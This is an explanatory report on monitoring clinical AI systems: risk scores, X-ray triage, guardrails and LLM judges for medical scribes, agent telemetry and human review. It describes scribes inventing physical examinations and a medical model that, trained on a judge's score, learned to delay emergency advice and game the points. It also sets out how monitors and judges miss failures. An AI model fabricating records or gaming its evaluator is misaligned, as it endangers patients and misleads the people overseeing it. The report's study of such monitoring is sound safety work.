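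Models that read images have less of this problem, because a bleed is on the scan whatever happens to the patient afterwards. For risk scores, a monitor needs to record who received treatment and when. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they nearly always do and the treatment is known to work, a falling positive predictive value may mean that treatment is preventing the outcomes the model predicted.

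### Correcting for treatment

One remedy is to check the model only on patients whom staff did not treat, since no treatment altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if the monitor compares patients with similar scores and staff choose whom to treat using only recorded information. It can also work if staff use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. Suppose nurses skip treatment for flagged patients who look well, and 15% of those patients deteriorate. That figure underestimates the model's positive predictive value, but a drop to 5% while the nurses' habits stay the same would still show that something else has changed.

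The method needs untreated patients with high scores, who are rare when clinicians trust the model. In the researchers' simulations, too much trust delayed detection.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value + (prevented outcomes per patient ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts prevented 20 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, or 0.02 per patient, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40, which matches the true value. Adding the 20 prevented cases to the 30 observed ones also restores the true sensitivity of 80%.

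The 20 is hard to estimate because the hospital has to work out how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients receive it because of the alerts. If the hospital believes that treatment saves a quarter of patients instead of half, the corrected value is only 27%. Estimates of treatment effects from ordinary records are unreliable because doctors treat sicker patients more often, and no test can prove that the analysis has accounted for every difference. The method worked well in simulations, but it covers only models that make one prediction per patient or stay, which excludes the many sepsis scores that update several times a day.

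The most reliable remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and track those patients' outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists such hold-out groups among the standard remedies but warns that randomised testing may be unethical. A hospital would have to withhold about 92 alerts to estimate a positive predictive value of 40% to within 10 percentage points. In the example, 37 of those patients would deteriorate, and an alert would have saved about 18 of them.

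Randomising treatment is hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts help. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether they help, or when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts readmissions, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. Randomising the appointments revealed faults sooner in some cases and later in others, so it isn't always worth the trouble. Using a monitor that didn't correct for treatment was worse, because it was the fastest to react to some faults and among the slowest to react to others.

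Without withholding any alerts, a hospital can also test whether they help by comparing the outcomes of patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 6%, a patient with a risk of 5.9% gets no alert and one with 6.1% does, although the two are almost equally ill. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) adapts this method, called regression discontinuity, to models that change over time. The method measures the benefit of alerts rather than the accuracy of predictions, and only for patients near the threshold.

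### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a model used to catch 90% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if that has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The usual formula for the number of true cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. If 7% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients to find 69 cases.

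The monitor would raise an alarm if the model missed 12 or more of the 69 patients. A model that still caught 90% would trigger it 4% of the time, and one that caught 80% would trigger it 75% of the time. The 75% is slightly less than the formula gives because the alarm threshold has to be a whole number of patients.

| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Patients at 7% prevalence | Patients at 1% prevalence |
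|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 3,600 | 25,300 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,000 | 6,900 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 290 | 2,000 |

All of these patients need labels, including those the model did not flag, because the unflagged group contains the cases it missed. The calculation also assumes a single check, so a hospital that repeats the check every week will have more false alarms unless it adjusts the threshold.

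A large hospital that scores 100 patients a day would reach 1,000 in ten days, while a small one that scores 100 a month would need ten months and then have to wait for the last labels. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic that uses AI on its 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the share of chest X-rays showing disease ranges from 1% to 20% in published reports. The clinic could collect 69 cases in about a month if the share were 20%, but would need 15 to 23 months if it were 1%.

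Small hospitals therefore can't expect to detect moderate drops in sensitivity by themselves. They can look for large drops, rely more on signals that don't need labels, or pool labels with other hospitals that use the same model. Pooling works for detecting a fault in the model itself, such as a bad update, but can hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

Results can be hard to interpret even when there are enough patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide to predict hospital admission and death. Sensitivity and positive predictive value both fell between 2016 and 2021, partly because the outcomes had become less common, which by itself lowers positive predictive value.

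### Subgroups

An overall figure can hide a failure in one group of patients. Nash and colleagues note that some studies of AI for chest X-rays found lower sensitivity in ethnic minority patients. But a hospital needs about 8,200 patients in total to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a group that makes up 12% of them.

Checking many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 40%. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the hospital has to limit the chance in each group to 0.5%, which raises the number of cases needed per group from 69 to 124. The hospital would then need nearly 15,000 patients across all groups to collect enough cases from the group that makes up 12% of patients.

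The best compromise is to choose a few groups in advance, based on where the model is most likely to fail or do the most harm. Comparing predicted with observed risk, instead of counting missed cases, also helps because it uses information from every patient. In the readmission simulations by Feng and colleagues, a check for overconfident predictions within groups was consistently the most powerful of the methods that corrected for treatment. However, it can raise an alarm about a small group for which the model was never well calibrated. Fosset and colleagues suggest combining data from several sites when one site has too few patients in a group, provided the sites define the group the same way.

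### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic has published one of the few detailed accounts of routine monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images. One, which measures body composition, accounts for about 8,200 of the weekly runs, while three others run three or four times a week. At four runs a week, collecting 1,000 cases would take nearly five years.

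The first algorithm went into use in November 2019, but systematic monitoring began only in spring 2024. Daily automated emails now alert IT staff to crashes and memory problems, and users report errors through the hospital's ticket system. Every week, the team reviews dashboards of run counts, failures and changes in scanner settings or patients. Each algorithm also has an annual review that includes users' opinions. Across all the algorithms, that is about one review every three weeks.

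Run counts, the simplest measure, exposed two failures. The count for an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain dropped to zero because someone had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the software. A prostate algorithm stopped running after a change in the computer systems, and the team retired it because another model already did the same job.

A third problem took much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and specialists had to outline them by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44 minutes. Each ticket looked like a separate problem. The annual review linked the crashes to new CT scanners, and then specifically to images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The software had run for more than an hour on some of these images before crashing. The team stopped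 sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

None of the problems that Cook and colleagues report was a fall in accuracy. The algorithms may have remained accurate, but the monitoring was also much better suited to finding crashes and missing images than to detecting a loss of accuracy. For three algorithms, the team saves the outlines after specialists have corrected them, which gives a label within the normal working day. Comparing the corrected outlines with the algorithm's originals shows how much it got wrong. The paper does not report sensitivity or staff hours, so other hospitals can't use it to estimate what such a programme would cost or how many errors it would catch.

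### Auditing X-rays that no radiologist reads

When a radiologist reads every X-ray, each report provides a label for checking the AI system's output. In autonomous reporting, the software classifies some chest X-rays as normal and issues those reports itself. Those X-rays get no radiologist's label, so a mistake may stay hidden until the patient falls ill.

Autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. A product called ChestLink has European approval for it, however. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas, which performs 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses ChestLink to separate normal from abnormal X-rays in preventive check-ups.

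Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software labels normal. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. A random sample also includes patients who never complain or come back.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to the size of such an audit. It tested a commercial system on 63,083 X-rays from live cases at five British hospital sites over a year. Radiologists didn't see the AI's results, so their reports were independent labels. The system classified 12,422 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The researchers first had to discard 412 apparent errors, about 13 for every real miss, that came from the software used to read the reports.

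The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. For an audit of autonomous reporting, the relevant figure is the miss rate among X-rays called normal, which is 0.25%, because nobody else would read those.

At that rate, an audit of 500 "normal" X-rays has a 29% chance of finding no misses. Finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.25% to 0.5% would take about 3,200 X-rays by the formula above, a quarter of those the system called normal in a year. An audit of practical size can therefore detect a serious breakdown, but not a doubling in the rate of a rare error.

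Hospitals can learn more from each reading by sampling more heavily from X-rays that the software only just classified as normal, or from high-risk patients such as smokers, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Mixing the audit cases into the ordinary worklist keeps radiologists from knowing that the software has already called those X-rays normal. It would also help with another problem that Nash and colleagues raise, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

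Later cancer diagnoses provide a second check that takes no radiologist's time. The hospital can search its records for patients who developed lung cancer after the software called their X-ray normal. However, the hospital has to wait a long time for these diagnoses. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, researchers followed patients for five months after the last X-ray, but a slow-growing tumour can take longer than that to cause symptoms.

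## Finding guardrail failures in language-model systems

A hospital can check a sepsis score against the eventual diagnosis, but a patient's later course doesn't reveal that a guardrail passed a note recording an examination that never happened. To find that error, someone has to compare the note with the consultation. Signals that are easier to collect, such as counts of the guardrail's decisions, mainly help reviewers choose which notes to read. Developers now also use AI models to do some of the reading.

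### How guardrails fail

In routine use, a guardrail can fail in four ways.

| Failure | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| It misses unsafe output | A filter passes "lungs clear" in the note of a telephone consultation | Nothing in the block log; later corrections, complaints, or failures in a sample of passed notes |
| It blocks sound output | A filter holds a note because the patient mentioned a sister's overdose | Staff release held notes unchanged or write them by hand |
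| A new workflow skips it | A clinic adopts a phone app that sends drafts straight to the record | Outputs with no guardrail decision attached |
| It changes after a vendor update | The vendor replaces the model behind the filter | The block rate jumps on one date, and the same test cases get different decisions |

Misses are the hardest to find because they leave no trace at the time. In the audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, two products wrote up examinations that could not have taken place, in notes from ten consultations. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. A fixed rule could catch many such notes, because the appointment system records which visits were by telephone.

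A hospital can easily find skipped guardrail checks by comparing the number of AI-drafted notes added to the health record each day with the number of guardrail decisions. If the record received 640 AI-drafted notes and the guardrail made 600 decisions, 40 notes went unchecked. The comparison doesn't cover unregistered tools. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may develop their own uses of a language model by refining prompts and never report those uses.

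A guardrail can also become outdated when the system it monitors changes. Pal and colleagues point out that companies often change an agent's prompts, tools and data sources, and that the description of what the agent may do must be updated to match. If a hospital lets its scribe draft referral letters as well as visit notes, a filter written for visit notes may hold sound letters and miss errors that occur only in letters.

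### Why a block rate is not an error rate

The block rate is the share of outputs that a guardrail stops. It combines three quantities:

block rate = share unsafe × share of unsafe outputs caught + share sound × share of sound outputs blocked.

A single number isn't enough to determine three unknowns. On each of the three hypothetical days below, a scribe drafts 600 notes and the guardrail blocks 15 (2.5%).

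| Day | Unsafe notes | Unsafe notes caught | Sound notes blocked | Unsafe notes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail works well | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| The guardrail misses most failures | 12 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| The scribe has become much worse | 40 | 14 | 1 | 26 |

The block rate is still useful for detecting sudden changes. With an average of 15 blocks a day, chance alone would produce between 8 and 23 on about 95% of days, so a day with none almost certainly means a fault. The monitor should count blocks separately for each rule. If the rule against invented examinations normally accounts for two of the 15 blocks and stops working, the total drops only to 13, which is within the normal range.

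Staff override rates are also a poor measure of wrongful blocks. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of an AI assistant that raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to these alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Counting every ignored alert as a false alarm would therefore have greatly overstated the assistant's false alarm rate.

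### A second policy and fixed test cases

A second, silent version of the guardrail, perhaps stricter or built on a different model, can check every output without blocking any. Suppose that, of 600 notes in a day, the live guardrail blocks 15, the silent one flags 20, and 12 are on both lists. A reviewer can then read the 11 notes on which they differ instead of all 600. The eight flagged only by the silent guardrail may include notes the live one should have blocked, and the three blocked only by the live guardrail may include notes it should have allowed.

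Running a second guardrail policy silently alongside the first works best when the two differ substantially. In tests at Uber by Pal and colleagues, a generic guardrail approved 25.0% of the cases it should have blocked, while one written for the agent's job approved 4.7%. Running the two together would have exposed many of the generic guardrail's misses. Policies that use the same model and similar wording are likely to miss the same failures. Neither comparison nor counting will reveal a failure that both policies pass.

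Fixed test cases can show whether the guardrail itself has changed. Every night, the hospital sends the same set of notes through it, for example 100 with known faults and 100 sound ones. Because the notes never change, a lasting change in the decisions must come from the guardrail and not from the scribe or the patients. If the test notes enter at the same point as real ones, the test will also show whether the guardrail has been disconnected.

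Guardrails based on language models don't always repeat their decisions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran eight versions of an AI judge three times on the same notes and got the same verdict about 93% of the time. At that rate, about 14 of the 200 test decisions would change from one night to the next even if the system stayed the same.

Fixed test cases can show that a known failure has returned, but not that the guardrail works on current notes. They also lose their value if developers adjust the guardrail until it passes them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping some cases sealed for this reason.

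### Reading a random sample of passed outputs

Only a random sample of the outputs a guardrail passed gives an unbiased estimate of how many failures it misses. The hospital draws this sample from the passed notes, and clinicians compare each note with the recording or transcript.

Suppose reviewers read 300 notes that passed the guardrail and find no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with finding none. At 600 notes a day, that would be about six failures daily. The rule of three approximates this upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of notes read.

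| Passed notes read, no failures found | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are valid only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, finding no failures in 300 notes is compatible with a failure rate of 2%. Reviewers should not know whether a note passed the guardrail, because a "passed" label could make them read less carefully.

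Hospitals should also sample high-risk outputs, such as notes that change a drug dose, but report those results separately. In the primary-care trial, the experts rated 42 of the 1,000 outputs somewhat unsafe or worse. That 4.2% applies only to outputs linked to red alerts, and the rate among all the assistant's outputs could be quite different.

The main argument for AI judges is that there are too many notes for people to read. At five minutes a note, a reviewer needs 25 hours to read 300 notes and 250 hours to read 3,000. One vendor's scribe drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues.

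### What AI judges do well

Simple software can verify a dose's arithmetic or confirm that an order reached the pharmacy, without a judge. A judge is useful when the check requires interpretation, such as whether a note mentions that the patient stopped a drug because of side effects.

Judges can do well on narrow tasks with clear criteria. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge of medical answers whose average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 to 0.62 after its developers added examples and scoring guidelines. The judge flagged some mistakes that human reviewers had missed, including drugs wrongly listed as asthma treatments.

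In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that, where researchers had compared LLM judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied greatly by task. Many studies compare the judge with few experts or none. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a separate review in which 13 of 49 studies had no human check of the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts.

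### When failures are rare, most flags are false

Even a good judge produces mostly false flags if failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It flags 40 of the 50 failures, but also about 300 of the 9,950 sound outputs (9,950 × 0.03).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound outputs | about 300 | about 9,650 | 9,950 |
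| Total | about 340 | about 9,660 | 10,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were failures, the same judge would flag 800 of them and wrongly flag 270 other outputs, so 75% of its flags would be correct.

A sensitivity of 80% is realistic for some tasks. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested judges on chatbot conversations about suicide. Depending on the model, the judges detected 77–85% of the responses that clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

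The judge in the example is still worth using as a filter for human review. Clinicians would find 40 failures by reading the 340 flagged outputs, but only one or two by reading 340 outputs chosen at random.

The judge is much less useful for estimating how common failures are. It flags 3.4% of outputs when the true failure rate is 0.5%. The standard correction is

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

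which here gives (0.0339 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77, or 0.5%. The result is correct only because the example assumes an exact false-flag rate. If that rate were 3.4% instead of 3%, the judge would flag about 340 outputs even with no failures at all, and the formula would still report a failure rate of about 0.5%. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.4 percentage points, clinicians would have to read about 7,000 sound outputs. For rare failures, it is more practical to have clinicians read all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest.

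### Judges overlook omissions

A judge is much better at noticing errors in a note than omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge without a criterion for follow-up advice could pass this note, and even judges told to check for completeness often miss omissions.

The best evidence is the experiment by Fox and colleagues on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair was a sound note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies the researchers removed a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in the other 202 they added or changed something. They tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged the note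 either once or eight times.

The researchers first measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy lower than the sound one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. The eight judges' rates were 79–94% for added or changed content and 50–63% for omissions.

In practice a judge sees only one version of a note, which makes the task harder. The table shows how often two of the eight judges flagged single notes, along with two methods that did better.

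| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts in a single call, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

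Rewording the instructions, taking votes and using software to optimise the prompt changed how often judges flagged notes but did little to help them tell faulty notes from sound ones. The researchers think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. Listing the facts first turns an open question ("is anything missing?") into a series of specific ones ("does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?").

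If 60 of a day's 600 notes had a significant omission, the single-call method would flag 22 of them and about 33 notes without one. The separate list-and-check method would flag 15 of the 60 and about 15 notes without one. It cost about ten times as much per note, but it identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check the flag in seconds. Neither method did well when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single-call method caught 4 of 57 such omissions and the list-and-check method caught none, although these omissions may matter less because a reader can still find the fact.

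The results depend partly on the model. Most of the tests used one GPT-family model, and the eight basic judges had no room to reason before answering. With a Gemini-family model that had room to reason, one of the basic designs flagged 19–21% of notes with omissions and 1–4% of sound ones. Settings also transferred poorly to real scribes' notes. The single-call method flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, a rule that would have flagged 44% of the real notes in which the earlier audit had found no failures. A hospital that adopts the method has to set the threshold on its own notes.

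*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found that judges were poor at detecting missing information, though on a different task. It compared judges with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete, and the judges' AUROC was 0.49–0.66. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers would still have required reviewing more than 90% of all answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, a disagreement that counting matching verdicts would have hidden.

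### The instructions can matter more than the notes

The wording of a judge model's instructions can change the measured failure rate more than a real change in the scribe would. In their audit of scribes, Fox and colleagues took 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes and had the same model review each one twice. Under a strict instruction to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, the model confirmed 9.3%. Under a lenient instruction to keep the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before signing, it confirmed 79.0%.

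The lenient review kept every error that the strict one had confirmed and added hundreds more, so the two differed in how readily they confirmed errors rather than in which ones they noticed. Neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians, working separately, reviewed a total of 13 possible errors that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This suggests clinicians' standards are closer to the lenient instruction, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

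The choice of judge model also mattered, though less. Under the same strict instruction, a model from another company confirmed 17.8% of the possible errors and flagged 55% of the notes, while the first model flagged 28%. Switching judge models could therefore nearly double a hospital's measured failure rate.

Strict instructions also bias reviewing models towards confirming errors that are easy to verify. Across the full audit, the models confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and values but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A dashboard based on such judgements would make omissions look rarer than they are.

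Similar problems arise when a team uses a judge to choose between two versions of a scribe. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that replacing the expert panel with one judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons. Judges may also favour longer answers, the first of two answers, or text from a related model. Randomising the order and hiding which model wrote each text reduce some of these biases.

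### Unsafe answers that pass

A language-model judge can agree with physicians most of the time and still pass nearly every unsafe answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the researchers changed the question to pass or fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of several models did no better than the best single judge.

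A hypothetical example from the same article shows how high agreement can hide missed unsafe notes. A judge and a group of clinicians rate 100 notes. The judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90%. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none.

The suicide-risk study was more encouraging, with sensitivity around 80%, so the 89–100% figure doesn't apply to every judge. The two evaluations differed in topics, questions and models. A hospital can't tell in advance which result its judge will resemble, so it should ask vendors for the number of unsafe outputs the judge missed instead of an overall agreement rate.

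### Testing a judge and keeping it reliable

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians apply the judge's criteria to the same cases without seeing the judge's scores or one another's. Comparing the clinicians with each other shows how much disagreement is normal, and it can be large. In one audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments it was compared with.

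Some criteria have a correct answer. For example, a note either contains the emergency advice or doesn't, and clinicians can resolve a disagreement by checking it again. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about other criteria, such as whether a note is complete enough. For those, we can show at most that a judge's ratings are within the range of the clinicians' ratings.

The hospital should set minimum sensitivity and specificity before the test, then keep everything about the judge fixed, including its model version, full prompt, criteria and settings. If any of these changes, the hospital needs to test the judge again.

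Both the scribe and the judge can change during use, and the effects of these changes are easy to confuse. A fixed set of clinician-labelled notes, combined with regular clinician review of new notes, helps to tell them apart.

| Judge's scores on the fixed notes | Fresh notes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Clinicians find no more failures than before | The judge has changed |
| Stay the same | Clinicians and judge both find more failures | The scribe or the patients have changed |
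| Stay the same | Clinicians find more failures, the judge doesn't | A new kind of failure that the judge can't detect |

The last case is the most worrying, because a monitor that relied on the judge alone would miss the failure. The clinicians' sample therefore has to include notes that the judge passed, as well as those it marked uncertain, because the judge can't refer a failure it doesn't detect.

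Developers can also make a judge less reliable by using it to improve the system it monitors. If a team tries 50 prompts for its scribe and keeps the one with the highest score, it may choose a prompt that produces errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a medical model on the total score from a list of criteria. The model learned to delay the decisive advice, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other suggestions. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria that were not used in training. A judge used to choose or train a scribe shouldn't be the only evidence that the scribe is safe.

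These recommendations come from a perspective article, not a trial of the procedure, and the article states that nobody has yet tested whether its requirements are feasible. The results on omissions and on instructions, however, come from controlled experiments in which the researchers changed one thing at a time.

### Monitoring by capability

Most hospitals with language models use them for several tasks, and monitoring each task separately can miss a fault they share. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. They argue that a sepsis model is fitted to one task and one population, so it will get worse as patients change. A general language model was not fitted to a single task or population, and its performance depends more on prompts, new medical knowledge and how staff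 use it.

In one example, a hospital uses the same model to write summaries of hospital stays, visit notes and discharge instructions. Information is occasionally reported missing in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. Together, the reports show that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length, and the hospital fixes the problem for all three tasks by shortening the input.

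A hypothetical example shows why combining the tasks helps. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces four such reports a week, and one week each produces seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more for a single task in about 11% of weeks, but 21 or more across all three in only about 1%. However, if only the discharge instructions go wrong, with ten reports while the other tasks stay at four each, the total of 18 is weaker evidence of a problem (about 6%) than the ten reports alone (under 1%). The hospital therefore needs both the combined count and the separate ones.

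Published criticism of the proposal is hard to find, but Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed list of capabilities, that hospitals can't check every measure by hand, and that very high-risk tasks will probably still need their own monitoring. The example of the long inputs is hypothetical, and they don't test whether the method finds faults sooner.

The scribe audit gives some support to both sides. Nine of eleven broad types of failure occurred in more than one product on the same consultation, which suggests shared weaknesses. But all 53 findings grouped as missing working diagnoses came from one product, and the invented examinations came from the other two. All three products summarise consultations, so a monitor that tracked only summarising as a whole would miss these differences.

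Another weakness of the proposed method is that judges screen all outputs and people review only the flagged ones. Judges detect omissions poorly, so this would miss much of the omitted information in the example. Having people also review a random sample of unflagged outputs would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

### Following an agent step by step

Mirto and colleagues note that agents often fail because of how their planning, memory and tools interact, even when each part passes its own test. A monitor therefore needs telemetry, a record of each step as it happens: which tool the agent used, what the tool returned, how long it took, whether there was an error and what the agent wrote next.

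*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested how much can be learned from such records. The study covered 2,823 runs of agents doing non-clinical tasks such as online research, and the researcher introduced most of the faults deliberately. The main monitor was a statistical model that learned from healthy runs to predict the measurements at the next step. It added up the differences between the predicted and actual measurements and raised an alarm once the total passed a limit. Recording and scoring a step took less than a millisecond, whereas an AI judge needs a full call to a language model.

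The monitor and an AI judge missed different faults. In a direct comparison, the judge detected all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which false or damaged material had entered the information the agent was using. The monitor detected all the cases of false or damaged material. It was less reliable on goal drift, detecting 66–86% of cases in four of five sets of runs, and it often missed other content problems, such as a tool returning the wrong document. Overall, the judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs.

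Fixed rules did better than the statistical monitor where they applied. One rule recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned, and another checked that the agent had completed every required step. Together they caught 96% of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the same rules caught 93% of failures with no false alarms.

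Similar rules are easy to write for some clinical tasks. For an agent that orders drugs, software can check that the agent opened the allergy list before placing the order, and that the weight it used to calculate the dose matches the patient's record. These rules need testing on real clinical agents, whose tasks are less uniform than those in the study.

The statistical monitor also needs retraining whenever the agent's model changes. When Dubey applied a monitor trained on one model's runs to another model doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.53, little better than chance, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Retraining it on the new model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. An unannounced vendor update could therefore cause a surge of false alarms at a hospital, although the surge would at least reveal that something had changed.

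Telemetry can't reveal a wrong value that looks normal. If a tool returns a potassium level of 4.3 when the laboratory measured 3.4, the agent's later steps may look the same as in an error-free run. Detecting the error requires comparing the returned value with the laboratory's own record.

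## Detecting weaker human review

A physician who knows the patient might notice a wrong potassium level even when an agent's telemetry looks normal. Hospitals count on clinicians to catch such errors, but a signed note looks the same whether or not the physician read it. To find out whether human review is getting weaker, a hospital has to measure it separately from the software.

### Four causes that need different measurements

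Reviewers can miss more errors because they defer to the AI, lose concentration, tire of alerts or lose skill.

| Cause | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A clinician who would have been right alone follows wrong AI advice | Judgements of the same cases with and without the AI |
| Falling vigilance | Attention drops late in a shift, or because errors are rare | Share of errors caught, by hour of the shift and place in the queue |
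| Alert fatigue | Clinicians dismiss alerts unread because there are too many | Alerts per shift, and dismissals of alerts that later proved right |
| Loss of skill | Clinicians get worse at doing the task without the AI | Performance on cases without the AI, over months |

Automation bias makes reviewers accept too many AI outputs and alert fatigue makes them dismiss too many, so the average acceptance rate across a hospital's AI systems could stay steady while both problems grow. Loss of skill may not show up in ordinary records, because a radiologist who has lost skill can still perform well until the AI is wrong or out of service.

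A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46–96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. If most of those alerts were useless, the clinicians were right to dismiss them. Fatigue becomes a more likely explanation when alerts per shift increase and staff dismiss a growing share of the alerts for patients who then deteriorate.

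### Why acceptance rates mislead

Whether a reviewer accepts an output is the easiest signal to collect but the hardest to interpret. The three hypothetical reviewers below each look at 1,000 outputs and accept 95% of them.

| Reviewer | AI errors | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
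| Mostly rejects sound outputs | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

A rise in the acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. An independent audit of the drafts can usually show which happened. If auditors still find errors in 5% of drafts and a reviewer accepts 98%, that reviewer rejected only 2% and so caught at most two in five of the drafts with errors.

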